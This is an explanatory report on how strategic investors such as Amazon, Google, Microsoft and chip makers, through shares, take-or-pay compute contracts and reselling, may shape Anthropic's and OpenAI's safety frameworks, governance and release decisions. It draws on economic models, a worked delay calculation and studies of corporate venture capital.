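# How strategic corporate investments in AI developers affect their safety incentives and independence

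## What strategic investors in AI developers own and sell

Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are two of the largest AI developers, the companies that train advanced AI models. Both needed far more computing power than their sales could pay for, and much of the money came from companies that sell computing power. Amazon and Google own large parts of Anthropic. Microsoft, Amazon and the chip maker Nvidia own parts of OpenAI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are cloud providers, which rent out computing power, and both developers rent from them. All three also resell Claude to business customers and build their own AI models.

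Some cloud providers that own shares in an AI developer also rent it computers, resell its models and sell rival ones. These ties may affect the developer's decision to delay or restrict a model. Suppose tests suggest that a new model from Anthropic or OpenAI could help criminals break into computer networks. The developer might want to hold it back for some months or give it only to selected customers. During a delay, the cloud providers would earn no fees from reselling the model, though their own models might pick up some of the business. The developer would still owe them for computers, and next year it would need more, probably from the same companies.

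No study has yet measured how these stakes affect AI safety. The evidence is indirect and comes from economic theory, research on corporate investors in other industries, contracts, and a few episodes at the developers.

### The investors and their contracts

A financial investor, such as a pension fund, wants only a return on its stake. A strategic investor buys partly to help its own business, for example by gaining a customer or a technology. The same investor can have both motives. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own 28% of Anthropic after its IPO*, estimated that Amazon and Google's combined paper profit on Anthropic was more than three times what Anthropic raised in its November 2026 IPO. With that much at stake, both companies have reason to care about Anthropic's share price, even if they first invested for other reasons.

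Economists have long studied a milder version of this arrangement, corporate venture capital (CVC), in which an operating company takes a minority stake in a young firm (the investee). The OECD, an intergovernmental body that does economic research, says CVC investors typically pursue the strategic aim of finding new technologies and markets while also seeking a financial return.

Much of an AI developer's tie to its investors comes from compute commitments rather than shares. These are promises to buy a stated amount of computing power, often over many years. Many are take-or-pay contracts, under which the buyer must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon minimum amounts "regardless of actual usage", according to the prospectus (the document a company publishes for people who may buy its shares) that Lichtenberg quotes.

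Take-or-pay matters for safety because it makes delaying a model more expensive. If a developer owes a cloud provider $1 billion a month and delays a model by three months, it still owes $3 billion for those months. It can use the computers for research or to run its older models, so the money isn't entirely lost, but the revenue that was supposed to cover the bill arrives late. Under a contract that charged only for use, the developer could cut its bill while it waited.

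A non-voting share gives its owner a claim on profits but no vote on general company matters. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its listing, describes a class of stock that has no vote except where the law requires one, and most of whose holders are "strategic business partners". So the investors that do the most other business with Anthropic have very little formal say in running it.

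If strategic investors influence anything, it is often a developer's safety framework, the published set of rules on which risks the developer tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. For example, if a model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon, the developer might tighten security or not release the model at all. Developers write these frameworks themselves and can largely rewrite them, so it is important to know who can put pressure on the developers.

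Independence here means a developer's ability to make a decision that its investors would oppose, and to bear the consequences. A developer is not very independent if it would run out of computing power within months of its investors turning against it, even if those investors have no votes.

### Who holds which role

The table covers six companies that do business with Anthropic, OpenAI or both, as of December 2026. A supplier provides cloud capacity or chips. A reseller offers the developer's models to its own customers, usually for a fee. A rival sells competing models.

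| Company | Developer | Investor | Supplier | Reseller | Rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | Anthropic | Yes | Cloud and chips | Yes | Yes (Nova) |
| Amazon | OpenAI | Yes | Cloud and chips | Yes | Yes (Nova) |
| Google | Anthropic | Yes | Cloud and chips | Yes | Yes (Gemini) |
| Google | OpenAI | None known | Cloud | Allowed since April 2026 | Yes (Gemini) |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | Yes | Cloud | Yes | Yes |
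| Microsoft | OpenAI | Yes | Cloud | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | Anthropic | Yes | Chips, largely through clouds | No | Not among leading models |
| Nvidia | OpenAI | Yes | Chips | No | Not among leading models |
| AMD | Anthropic | Yes | Chips | No | No |
| AMD | OpenAI | No; OpenAI can earn AMD shares | Chips | No | No |
| Broadcom | Anthropic | Yes, and lender | Chips, on lease | No | No |
| Broadcom | OpenAI | None known | Custom chips | No | No |

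The roles listed for the cloud providers and Nvidia at Anthropic are based on a similar tally in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). The cloud providers have an entry in every column. Amazon does so for both OpenAI and Anthropic. It owns part of each, although the two compete with each other, and it sells its own Nova models in competition with both. When OpenAI (2026) announced Amazon's investment in February, it also named Amazon the only outside cloud distributor of Frontier, its product for running teams of AI agents, and committed to using Amazon's Trainium chips.

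Google's tie to OpenAI is the weakest of the cloud relationships. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) notes that OpenAI already had a deal with Google's cloud business by April 2026. New terms with Microsoft that month allowed OpenAI to sell its products through any cloud. For Google, the table records only that OpenAI has this permission.

Chip makers have a simpler position because they mostly want to sell chips and have no leading model to protect. Nvidia's stake in OpenAI came with a promise by OpenAI to use large amounts of Nvidia hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI raises 110 billion in largest ever private tech funding round*. AMD announced in July 2026 that it would supply Anthropic, invest in it and use Claude widely among its engineers, which makes AMD a customer as well. AMD also supplies OpenAI, but in that deal OpenAI receives AMD stock as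 it installs AMD chips and meets other conditions, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and accepts notes, a form of debt, instead of cash rent, according to the contracts described in Rijo's (2026) *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Broadcom and OpenAI announced in October 2025 that they would develop custom chips together.

In the prospectus passages that Lichtenberg quotes, Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its investors, customers, distributors and competitors at the same time, and calls the resulting conflicts of interest "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Lawyers write the risk section of a prospectus to cover everything that might go wrong, so that shareholders cannot later claim they were not warned. The warning therefore shows that a conflict is possible, but not that one has changed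 a decision.

Suppliers can also depend on the AI developers that buy from them. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the yearly value of Anthropic's commitments with each supplier's revenue. The ratio was more than a third for Broadcom and a few percent for Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Broadcom would have a hard time punishing a customer of that size, whereas Google could lose Anthropic's business without major damage.

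### How an investor could influence a developer

A strategic investor could influence an AI developer through votes and board rights, through contract terms, or through the developer's dependence on it for supplies and sales. A safeguard against one of these channels may do nothing about the others.

Votes and board rights are the most familiar source of influence. A shareholder with votes can help to elect directors or block a sale of the company, and some investors negotiate a right to appoint a director or to be consulted before certain decisions. Anthropic has largely denied its strategic investors this influence. They hold non-voting stock, and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can elect a majority of the board. Anthropic also defines its principal holders and related persons by their voting shares, so this arrangement leaves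 the largest relationships in the prospectus outside the sections meant to disclose related parties, as Cape Fear Advisors point out. Outsiders have to piece those relationships together from elsewhere.

Contract terms can constrain a developer even when its investors have no votes. Under a parity clause, for instance, a developer must offer its models on a partner's cloud as early, and in as good a version, as on its own service. This would hinder a cautious developer that wanted to launch a risky model on its own service first, where it can watch for misuse and withdraw the model quickly. The terms that OpenAI agreed with Microsoft in April 2026 go further in one respect. According to OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, its products ship first on Microsoft's cloud, unless Microsoft cannot support what they need and chooses not to. OpenAI can still delay a product's release under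 this term.

In milestone financing, the investor releases money only when the developer meets a target, such as revenue earned or chips installed. Amazon agreed to pay the smaller part of its OpenAI investment at the start and the larger part once "certain conditions are met", according to OpenAI's announcement. Rijo reported that Google can tie some of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. If delaying a model causes a developer to miss such a target, the developer loses investment as well as sales. How often this would happen depends on how hard the targets are to meet, and Anthropic redacted the revenue targets in the contracts it filed.

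A developer can depend on a strategic investor without any contract clause requiring it to. Staff at the FTC, the US competition and consumer-protection agency, studied three partnerships between cloud providers and developers and reported in January 2025 that a cloud provider might consider limiting the computing power it makes available. They also described how long it can take to switch from one company's AI chips to another's. Developers can depend on cloud providers for sales too. Cloud marketplaces brought in a little under half of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to prospectus figures that Lichtenberg reports, and the arrangement lets the cloud providers see Anthropic's prices. Dependence can affect a developer's decisions even if the investor makes no threats, because an executive who will be asking Amazon for more chips in the autumn has a reason to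 avoid a quarrel with Amazon in the summer. This influence is hard to study because there are no documents about quarrels that never happened.

Anthropic has responded by using several suppliers. It runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD and manages them as one pool, although it still called Amazon its primary cloud provider and training partner in a funding announcement published by the Singaporean investment fund GIC. Having several suppliers protects a developer when one of them wants something the others don't, such as exclusive access to a model, but much less when they all want the same thing. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete hard with one another, but each earns fees when Claude sells through its cloud, so each has some reason to want the next Claude sooner.

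The effects of an investor's stake are also hard to separate from those of its cloud contract in nearly all the evidence on this subject. A developer would owe the same amount if it rented the same computers on the same terms from a company that owned none of its shares. So if take-or-pay contracts push developers to release models early, the stake is responsible only if it helped produce the contract. It sometimes clearly did, since FTC staff found that developers had agreed to spend a set amount of the money they received on cloud services from the investor that provided it.

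### What an investor might change

The relevant outcomes are a developer's safety commitments, governance structure and release decisions. Safety commitments are what the developer promises in its safety framework, and how firmly. Governance structure means who chooses the directors and whose interests they must weigh. Release decisions cover when a model comes out, who may use it and with what safeguards.

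A developer could keep a demanding safety framework and an independent board and still launch a month earlier than its safety staff would like, because a large bill is due. It could also weaken its framework for reasons unrelated to investors, such as a competitor's new model. Investors can also push for more safety. A cloud provider that resells a model to banks and government departments may insist on better security than the developer would have chosen, to protect its own reputation. How any single investor balances these motives is an open question, and the balance may differ between the part of Amazon that rents out servers and the part that builds Nova.

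Outsiders can also see some outcomes more easily than others. Safety frameworks are public, so anyone can easily compare this year's version with last year's. Charters and share-sale documents reveal a good deal about governance, at least once a company sells shares to the public. Release decisions are the hardest to see. A company that launches a model seldom publishes the case for having waited, and if an investor's wishes came up in the discussion, the minutes stay private.

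### How these deals differ from ordinary corporate venture capital

Research on corporate venture capital (CVC) provides the closest thing to a body of statistics on this question, but AI deals differ from ordinary CVC in three ways that limit the comparison. First, the investments can be much larger relative to the investor. A corporate venture program usually holds many small positions, and its parent could write off most of them without troubling its shareholders. Amazon's holding in Anthropic had a book value equal to about a third of Amazon's yearly revenue, by Cape Fear Advisors' calculation, so Amazon's top executives have strong reason to pay attention to it. Second, AI developers depend more on their investors as suppliers. An ordinary corporate investor may hope that a start-up will buy its products or build on its platform, but the start-up can generally find what it needs elsewhere.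 An AI developer gets its most expensive input from its investors, and part of the investment goes back to them as payment. Third, more of the harm from bad decisions can fall on outsiders. When a corporate investor steers a software start-up badly, the losses fall mainly on the start-up's owners, staff and customers. An AI model that helps someone attack a hospital's computers harms people who never dealt with the developer or the investor, and neither company is likely to pay for all the damage. The OECD's researchers judged the effects of CVC by counting patents, citations and acquisitions, which would not capture that kind of harm.

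## Economic models of an investor that is also a supplier or rival

Amazon makes money when Claude sells, because it owns shares in Anthropic and rents it computers. It loses money when a customer picks Claude over Amazon's own Nova models. Economists have studied investors with mixed interests like these for more than twenty years, and their models help show when such an investor would want an AI developer to hurry or to wait.

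### Taking money from a partner or a rival

*A theory of strategic venture investing* (Hellmann, 2002) models an entrepreneur who can raise money from a strategic investor or an independent venture capitalist. The strategic investor's business may fit well with the start-up's, but the investor also has that business to protect. The entrepreneur's best choice depends on whether the start-up's product is a substitute for the investor's or a complement, so that sales of one lift sales of the other.

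A start-up whose product complements a strategic investor's own should take that investor's money. In *Are Corporate Venture Capitalists Better at Improving the Portfolio Firms' Performances?*, Moraca recounts an early case in which the chemical maker DuPont invested in General Motors in 1914 and sold the car maker more goods as it grew. If the start-up's product is a mild substitute for the investor's, the entrepreneur does better with an independent fund. If it is a strong substitute, the entrepreneur should take money from both, with the fund as the active lead investor and the strategic investor passive. The entrepreneur's expected return is lowest for a mild substitute.

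According to Masulis and Nahata, in *Financial Contracting with Strategic Investors*, a rival that partly owns a start-up might oppose a promising product that competes with its own, push a less profitable one that complements its own, or use what it learns about the start-up's technology to build a competitor. They tested Hellmann's ideas on corporate-backed start-ups that had gone public, and classed 45% of the corporate investors as competitors of the start-up. Those competitors held a smaller share of board seats than complementary investors did, even after allowing for the size of their holdings, and they paid higher prices for their shares. Entrepreneurs therefore seem to recognize the danger and demand better terms from rivals. The sample contains only start-ups that reached the stock market, which may have handled their investors better than most.

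Claude is both a complement to and a substitute for Amazon's and Google's products, because it brings business to their clouds but takes business from their AI models. The non-voting shares they hold in Anthropic closely resemble what Hellmann recommends when a venture is a strong substitute for the investor's business, but a shareholder without votes can still play an active role as a supplier.

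### Why races attract corporate money

*Organization and Financing of Innovation* (Fulghieri and Sevilir, 2009) shows that competition gives strategic investors a further reason to pay for research. In its model, two large firms race to produce the same innovation, each with its own research team. A firm earns a monopoly profit if it alone succeeds, and less if both do. Each firm can either own its team or leave it independent. An independent team works harder because it owns whatever it discovers and can bargain for half of the proceeds.

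An independent team needs cash, however. If it raises the cash by selling shares to outsiders, it gives up part of its half and has less reason to work hard. The corporate partner can avoid this by providing the money itself. When the partner has no rival, it still leaves some of the funding to outsiders, and the team keeps a fraction 1 − 1/(2α²) of its equity, where α is the productivity of the team's effort relative to the partner's. If the team is one and a half times as productive, it keeps about 78% and sells 22%.

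As competition gets fiercer, the partner provides more of the team's funding, and beyond a certain point it provides all of it. The partner wants the team to win and to discourage the other firm, which tries less hard when it expects a strong opponent. But the other firm reasons the same way, so both provide more money and both become more likely to succeed. The result is similar when the outside investor is a venture capitalist who contributes expertise as well as cash, although the partner then leaves more of the funding to the venture capitalist.

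In this model, the corporate partner's shares have no effect on the team's effort, because the two sides renegotiate their original agreement once there is an innovation to sell. The partner speeds up the research by funding it, so that the team doesn't have to sell shares to anyone else. This fits the suspicion that an AI developer's contracts and funding needs matter more than the size of any investor's stake.

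The model fits AI imperfectly, though. It assumes that only the corporate partner can turn the innovation into a product, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI sell their own products. Fulghieri and Sevilir also predicted that corporate money would suit early-stage projects best, yet Amazon invested in OpenAI in the largest private funding round on record. More important for this report, the model includes only one kind of effort, which makes success more likely, so it cannot represent anyone hurrying at the expense of care.

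### Rewarding what is easy to measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who have several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. A bonus makes these workers work harder, but it also changes how they divide their effort among tasks. One of the paper's examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to students' test scores. Critics argued that teachers would spend more time on the basic skills in the tests and less on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

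Suppose an employer can measure one task exactly and the other not at all. A simplified version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula gives the best bonus for an extra hour of measured work:

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × d

B₁ is the value of an hour of measured work, B₂ is the value of an hour of unmeasured work, and d is the number of unmeasured hours that each extra measured hour displaces. If B₁ is $100, B₂ is $150 and d is 0.5, the best bonus is $25. If B₂ is $200 instead, the best bonus is zero, even though the measured work is useful and easy to check.

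They gave a starker example of a builder renovating a house. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

The thoroughness of an AI company's safety testing is harder to measure than its revenue or launch dates. When a search for dangerous abilities finds nothing, the report can look much the same whether the search was careful or careless. If an investor makes its funding depend on revenue, as in some milestone financing, the developer has a reason to move staff and computers from testing to sales. This is true even if the investor has no view about safety.

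Holmstrom and Milgrom also offer a counterargument. People who own an asset have a reason to look after it, so strong rewards for output do less damage. They noted that a franchisee who runs a fast-food restaurant keeps at least 90% of its sales revenue after royalties, while the manager of a company-owned restaurant typically gets no explicit reward for sales or profit. Anthropic and OpenAI are more like the franchisee because they own their reputations, which a serious accident would damage. This protects the public only to the extent that the developer itself bears the damage from an accident.

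Research at the companies gives weak evidence of the same pattern. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39%, was about better ways of training models on human feedback, some of which also make a chatbot more useful to customers. None were about the risks of AI systems interacting with each other, or about controlling a model that might be working against its developer. But 24% were about understanding models' inner workings, which had less obvious commercial value at the time. The count leaves out unpublished work, and it includes no developer without a big technology company behind it, so it can't show that investors caused the pattern.

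### How much safety would profit pay for?

A more recent paper, *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), models AI safety directly. In it, one company provides an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The AI model cuts each agency's costs, but it sometimes misbehaves, for example by giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking. The agency then loses reputation or pays a penalty, while the AI provider bears none of this loss directly.

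Both sides can make the model safer by collecting more training data. The provider moves first and decides how much to collect. Each agency then negotiates a fee with the provider, adds safety data of its own, and decides how much to sell. An agency's cost per sale is

c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the agency's own safety data and n is the provider's. The cost a would remain even with perfect training. The parameter b sets the size of the accident costs that training can reduce, and β sets how quickly more data reduces them. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data suits each agency less well than the agency's own data.

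Competition makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and takes customers from the others, which benefits that agency but not the group. With five agencies, a product similarity of 0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1, and β equal to 1, the formulas give about 1.5 times as much safety data as would maximise joint profit, provided the AI company itself contributes little.

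The AI provider tends to have the opposite problem. Its safety data helps every agency, but it recovers only part of the benefit through fees. If it charges a flat subscription, captures half of the gains in negotiation, and has a ρ of 0.5, it collects roughly a quarter of the data that would be best for the group, as long as the agencies are still collecting some themselves. The agencies would be willing to pay it to collect more, but they don't because each negotiates separately.

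Tsoy's sketch of a market with several AI providers suggests that competition would lower fees without changing how much anyone invests in safety. Moving some of the agencies' existing liability to the provider doesn't change safety investment either, because the provider raises its fees to cover the liability. New liability can work better, at least when safety training can prevent most of the accidents.

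These results apply to everyday mistakes, because Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. Tsoy also assumes that accidents become rarer in a smooth, predictable way as safety data grows, and that extra safety training never makes the model less useful. These assumptions are reasonable when the risk is bad advice about a hotel booking, but much less so when the model might help someone build a weapon.

The model has no shareholders, but it suggests how a strategic stake could improve safety. An agency that owned part of the provider would count the provider's profit as well as its own savings from fewer accidents. It would therefore want more safety work than the provider would choose alone. A cloud provider that owns part of Anthropic and resells Claude to banks is in a similar position.

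### When would an investor favour a delay?

Tsoy's economic model has no release date, so it can't show whether an investor would want to delay the release of a risky AI model, but a simple calculation can. Suppose a developer has finished an AI model and could spend another t months testing and fixing it, which would lower the probability of a serious accident by Δp.

Suppose an investor owns a share s of the developer. In an accident, the developer would lose L through lawsuits, fines and departing customers, and the investor would bear sL of that. The investor would also lose H in its own business, perhaps because cloud customers left or governments restricted AI products in general. If delay lowers the probability of an accident by Δp, it is worth Δp(sL + H) to the investor.

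Delay also has costs. Each month the developer gives up profit π, of which the investor's share is sπ. The investor loses μ, its profit margin on the computing power that the developer would have bought. Against this, some customers who can't get the new model will buy the investor's own, which brings in g. The investor favours delay if

Δp(sL + H) ≥ t(sπ + μ − g)

In an example with invented numbers, an investor owns 14% of a developer, and a two-month delay lowers the probability of an accident by one percentage point. An accident would cost the developer $20 billion and the investor's other businesses $10 billion. Each month of delay costs the developer $500 million in profit. The investor loses $150 million a month in supply margin but gains $80 million from its rival product.

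A two-month delay gains the investor 1% of $12.8 billion, or $128 million, but costs it $140 million a month, or $280 million in total. So the investor wants the developer to release the model now.

The investor's decision changes if the cloud contract is take-or-pay and everything else stays the same. In the first version, the developer paid only for the computers it used, so it saved $300 million a month by not serving the new model. Under take-or-pay it owes that money anyway, so its lost profit rises to $800 million a month. The investor no longer loses any supply margin (μ is zero), so its cost of delay drops to $64 million and it now accepts the delay.

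| | Pay for use | Take-or-pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of the delay to the investor | $128m | $128m |
| Cost of the delay to the investor | $280m | $64m |
| Fall in accident probability needed for the investor to favour delay | 2.2 points | 0.5 points |
| Value of the delay to the developer | $200m | $200m |
| Cost of the delay to the developer | $1.0bn | $1.6bn |
| Fall in accident probability needed for the delay to pay for the developer | 5 points | 8 points |

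A take-or-pay contract makes the investor more willing to wait and the developer less willing. The investor could sincerely tell the developer to take all the time it needs, even though the contract added $600 million to the developer's cost of waiting. A developer can therefore face financial pressure even if no investor asks for anything.

If the developer in the example considered only profit, it would release the model under either contract. It would wait only if it also cared about harm to other people and valued that harm at $80 billion or more under pay for use, or $140 billion or more under take-or-pay. A developer that meant to be cautious might well wait under pay for use but release under take-or-pay.

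The example probably overstates the cost of waiting. It treats two months of sales as lost for good, although many customers would buy later, and it puts no value on the spare computers. But a developer short of cash can't always afford to wait, even when waiting would pay off in the end.

### Do investors with more to lose favour caution?

In the example, the investor is more cautious than the developer under both contracts. A fall of 2.2 percentage points in the probability of an accident is enough to make it favour delay, while the developer needs a fall of at least 5 points. This is because an accident could hurt the investor's other businesses, and its rival product gains from the delay. This is the basic case that strategic investors might improve safety, since a large company with a brand to protect may worry about accidents more than a young company whose future depends on its next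 model.

Corporate investors seem to dislike risk in some respects. Masulis and Nahata cite earlier research which found that these investors' contracts typically emphasize protection against losses over a share in big gains. Managers of corporate venture funds also seldom get the 20% to 30% share of profits that independent venture capitalists typically get, so they have less to gain from risky bets. But these contracts protect the investor's money, and an investor can be careful about financial losses without having a view on safety risks, such as whether a model helps hackers.

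A larger stake doesn't necessarily make an investor more cautious either. In the take-or-pay example, the investor favors delay because of what it owns outside the developer. Each extra percentage point of ownership in the developer adds $2 million to the value of the delay and $16 million to its cost, so with a stake above about 19%, the investor would prefer release.

Some investors, such as large pension funds, own shares across the whole economy. A fund that owns 1% of the developer and 1% of every other company would bear 1% of the damage that an accident did to all of them. If the fund has no supply contracts and no rival product, it should favour the delay under pay for use once the accident would cost other companies more than $80 billion, as a bad enough cyberattack might. But the fund would have little reason to act. If the accident would cost other companies $100 billion, the fund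 would gain only about $2 million from the delay, and it would struggle to secure a delay with 1% of the shares.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have far more influence than such a fund but are less diversified, and much of their other business also gains when AI spreads quickly. With pay-for-use contracts, the investor in the example would favour delay only if its own loss in an accident were at least $25 billion, rather than $10 billion. Whether real losses would be that large depends on how governments and customers reacted. Google would suffer badly if an accident involving Claude led governments to restrict every advanced model, but it might even gain if customers moved from Claude to Gemini.

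Some investors own parts of competing developers, as Amazon does with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Leccese, venture capitalists who own competing start-ups consider that competition when deciding how involved to be in each one. If Anthropic delayed a model and some customers went to OpenAI, Amazon would recover part of its loss through its OpenAI shares. Sales of Amazon's own Nova models would also reduce its loss from the delay.

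An investor that loses little money from a delay doesn't necessarily care about safety, though. Suppose extra testing would make no difference, so that Δp is zero. The investor in the take-or-pay example would still favour delay if its rival products gained more than $112 million a month from it. It would then want to hold back even a perfectly safe model, which is the conflict of interest that worried Hellmann. Customers who switched to the investor's products might also get a model no safer than the delayed one.

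Even an investor that wanted more caution might find it hard to insist on it. Arping and Falconieri (2009) argued in *Strategic versus Financial Investors* that strategic investors have more reason to encourage effort, because they take effects on their own business into account, but that the same interests weaken their threat to stop funding a project that does badly. Something similar could apply to safety promises. A cloud provider that dropped a developer for breaking its own safety framework would lose a major customer and a model that it resells, so the developer might reasonably doubt that the provider would carry out a threat to do so.

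The delay condition leaves out harm to outsiders. L includes only what the developer would lose and H only what the investor would lose, and a company's shareholders normally can't lose more than their shares are worth, however much damage the company does. If the accident in the example would cost outsiders $200 billion, the two-month delay is worth $2 billion to them. That's more than the delay costs the developer under either contract, but neither company has a financial reason to count it unless the law makes it pay for the harm.

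## Studies of corporate-backed firms: priorities and risk-taking

Economic models can show why a corporate investor might want a start-up to change course, but not how often start-ups do. To find out, economists have compared thousands of start-ups that took corporate money with those backed only by independent venture capital funds. Most of these studies count patents, because patent records are public and go back decades. Research on drug companies examines decisions more like an AI developer's decision about a risky model. A drug company must decide several times whether to keep testing a drug on people or abandon it, and outsiders can later see how well the drug worked.

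### Corporate money and patents

Chemmanur, Loutskina and Tian (2014), in *Corporate Venture Capital, Value Creation, and Innovation*, studied 2,129 venture-backed companies that went public between 1980 and 2004. At least one corporate investor had backed 462 of them, and the rest had only independent venture capitalists. The researchers counted each company's patents to measure how much it invented, and counted later patents that cited them as a rough measure of their importance.

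The corporate-backed companies filed an average of 4.0 patents a year around the time of their listing, while the others filed 1.6. But the corporate-backed ones were slightly larger and spent more on research. After adjusting for these and other differences, Chemmanur and colleagues estimated that corporate-backed companies filed 27% more patents in the three years before listing and 45% more in the four years starting with the listing. Their patents also received 18% more citations before the listing and 13% more after it.

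The advantage came mainly from two groups of industries: drugs, medical instruments and chemicals in one, and computers and electronics in the other. Software and internet companies with corporate investors seemed no more inventive than those without. It is therefore unclear whether the result applies to AI developers, which mostly write software but depend heavily on their investors' hardware.

*The performance effects of corporate venture capital* (Haslanger, Lehmann and Seitz, 2022) combined 32 studies with a total of 105,950 observations. Corporate investment was associated with better results on strategic measures, such as patent citations and new products, but not on financial ones, such as the chance of going public. The link was clear in information and communications technology but not significant in health care, where Chemmanur and colleagues had found a strong effect. The average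 covers benefits to the investors as well as to the start-ups. If most of the studies share a bias, combining them narrows the margin of error but does not remove the bias.

The benefit seems to depend on whether the investor has something the start-up lacks. Haslanger and colleagues report that Alvarez-Garrido and Dushnitsky (2016) showed that biotechnology start-ups gain from a corporate investor's experience with drug approvals and patent applications. Park and Steensma (2012) found that corporate money helped most when a start-up needed specialised assets that established companies own, or when its market was very uncertain. AI developers fit this description well, because few companies can supply the computing power they need. But the start-ups in these studies gained by inventing more, which for an AI developer could simply mean building more capable models sooner.

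### Choosing good firms or changing them

If a chip maker invests in ten start-ups that already have excellent engineers, they will probably file more patents than other start-ups even if the chip maker never advises them. Economists call this a selection effect, meaning that the difference comes from which firms investors pick rather than from how investors change them. The same problem would affect any comparison of AI developers. Anthropic presented itself as a safety-focused company before Amazon and Google bought shares in it, so a strict safety policy at Anthropic is not evidence that either investor asked for one.

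Researchers can't assign investors to start-ups at random, which would be the best way to remove selection effects, so Chemmanur and colleagues tried two substitutes. In one, they used each company's size, profits, research spending and other traits to estimate how likely it was to have a corporate investor. They then compared each corporate-backed company with three companies from the same industry and listing year that were about equally likely to have a corporate investor but didn't. On a logarithmic scale, this matching reduced the gap in patents from 0.61 to 0.24 for the years before listing, and from 0.83 to 0.41 for the years after. So half or more of the raw gap seems to reflect the kinds of companies that corporate investors back. Matching also removed most of the advantage in citations.

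The researchers acknowledged a weakness in their matching. They had financial data only from the year of the listing, often years after the first investment. By then the investor might already have changed the company's size or research budget, so matching could remove some of the investor's influence along with the selection effect. Matching also can't control for anything missing from the financial data, such as the founders' talent.

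Their other method, difference-in-differences, compares changes rather than levels. If corporate-backed start-ups went from two patents a year to five while other start-ups went from two to four, the method would attribute one extra patent a year to corporate backing, not three. Chemmanur and colleagues applied it to start-ups in a large venture capital database, including those that never went public. Start-ups whose first funding came from a corporate investor initially filed about as many patents as the others. They filed about 2% more in the second year after the investment and 7.5% more by the fifth. Among start-ups that investors later wrote off, there was no significant difference.

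This makes it unlikely that corporate investors were only choosing companies that already invented more, though they may have been good at spotting companies that were about to. Chemmanur and colleagues thought the investors' influence was the likelier explanation but could not rule out selection.

More recent work hasn't settled the matter. Shuwaikh, Khemiri and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Innovation Output of Companies Backed by Corporate, Independent and Syndicated Venture Capital*, examined 4,406 North American venture capital deals from 1998 to 2019 and also found more innovation at corporate-backed companies. However, they cite Bertoni and colleagues (2013), who found that the corporate advantage disappeared after they controlled for selection.

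Investors might also change what a start-up works on without changing how much it invents. Zhang (2025), in *From Failure to Innovation*, studied the patents of US start-ups that had closed, been sold or gone public, 7,808 of which had corporate investors. The start-ups that failed had a larger share of their patents in fields new to the investor than the successful ones did. This difference already existed when the investor first bought in, and the failed start-ups' research shifted no more afterwards than that of the successful ones. Zhang concluded that corporate investors choose start-ups that are already adventurous, rather than push start-ups into risky experiments for their own benefit. If that is also true in AI, a developer with strategic investors and a bold research program probably had the program before they invested.

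### Why the OECD found fewer patents

The OECD's study, *Corporate venture capital and start-up innovation in the digital age* (Berger, Calligaris and colleagues, 2026), reached nearly the opposite result from the older work on patents. It linked 240 corporate venture programs to more than 44,000 start-ups worldwide. The programs belonged to 116 large companies in North America and Europe and, according to the OECD, made up about 80% of all corporate venture capital activity. After their first corporate investment, start-ups filed fewer patents relative to comparable start-ups with other venture capital. The drop was largest when the investor came from a highly digital industry, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft do. However, the corporate-backed start-ups' patents received more citations.

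Even patents that the start-ups filed before the investment drew more citations. An investor can't improve an invention that already exists, so at least part of the increase must have another cause. The OECD suggests that a corporate investor makes a start-up's technology more visible. These investors may also be good at choosing inventions that other companies will later find useful.

The companies in Chemmanur's main sample had all gone public by 2004, while the OECD's database covers companies founded between 2000 and 2025. Berger and colleagues note that start-up finance has since become more global and digital, and that a few dominant companies now play a large role in it. According to the OECD, large companies increasingly back start-ups whose technology complements their own products or platforms, and these start-ups may then adapt their work to the investor's needs and do less independent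 research. The OECD's other explanation is that highly profitable technology companies now invest more for financial returns, which could favour a few promising inventions over many smaller ones.

The timing of the investment might also matter. The OECD found that corporate investors target start-ups with large patent portfolios. A start-up may file many patents on its main invention and then fewer while it builds a product. If corporate investors tend to invest after the early filings, patenting will fall relative to the comparison group whatever the investors do, unless that group is at the same stage. But in the older data, corporate investors tended to back younger firms in earlier rounds, and these firms and the comparison group were filing patents at similar rates at the time of investment.

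The average advantage could also have shrunk because corporate investors moved money into software, where Chemmanur and colleagues found no advantage. That would explain why the advantage disappeared, but not why patenting fell. The change of period can't be the whole explanation either, because Shuwaikh and colleagues still found an advantage in data that run to 2019. Their study covers only North America and far fewer companies, so both results may be right for the firms they describe.

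For AI developers, the OECD's explanation about platforms matters more than the number of patents. Making a model run well on Amazon's chips, for example, could take engineers away from safety work, though none of these studies tested whether that happens.

Patents are a poor measure of safety work. Companies file them to protect inventions, whereas much safety work consists of running tests, fixing problems and deciding not to release something. A fall in patents could therefore accompany either more safety work or less. Patent counts can also reflect legal strategy, since some young companies keep their inventions secret so that competitors can't copy them.

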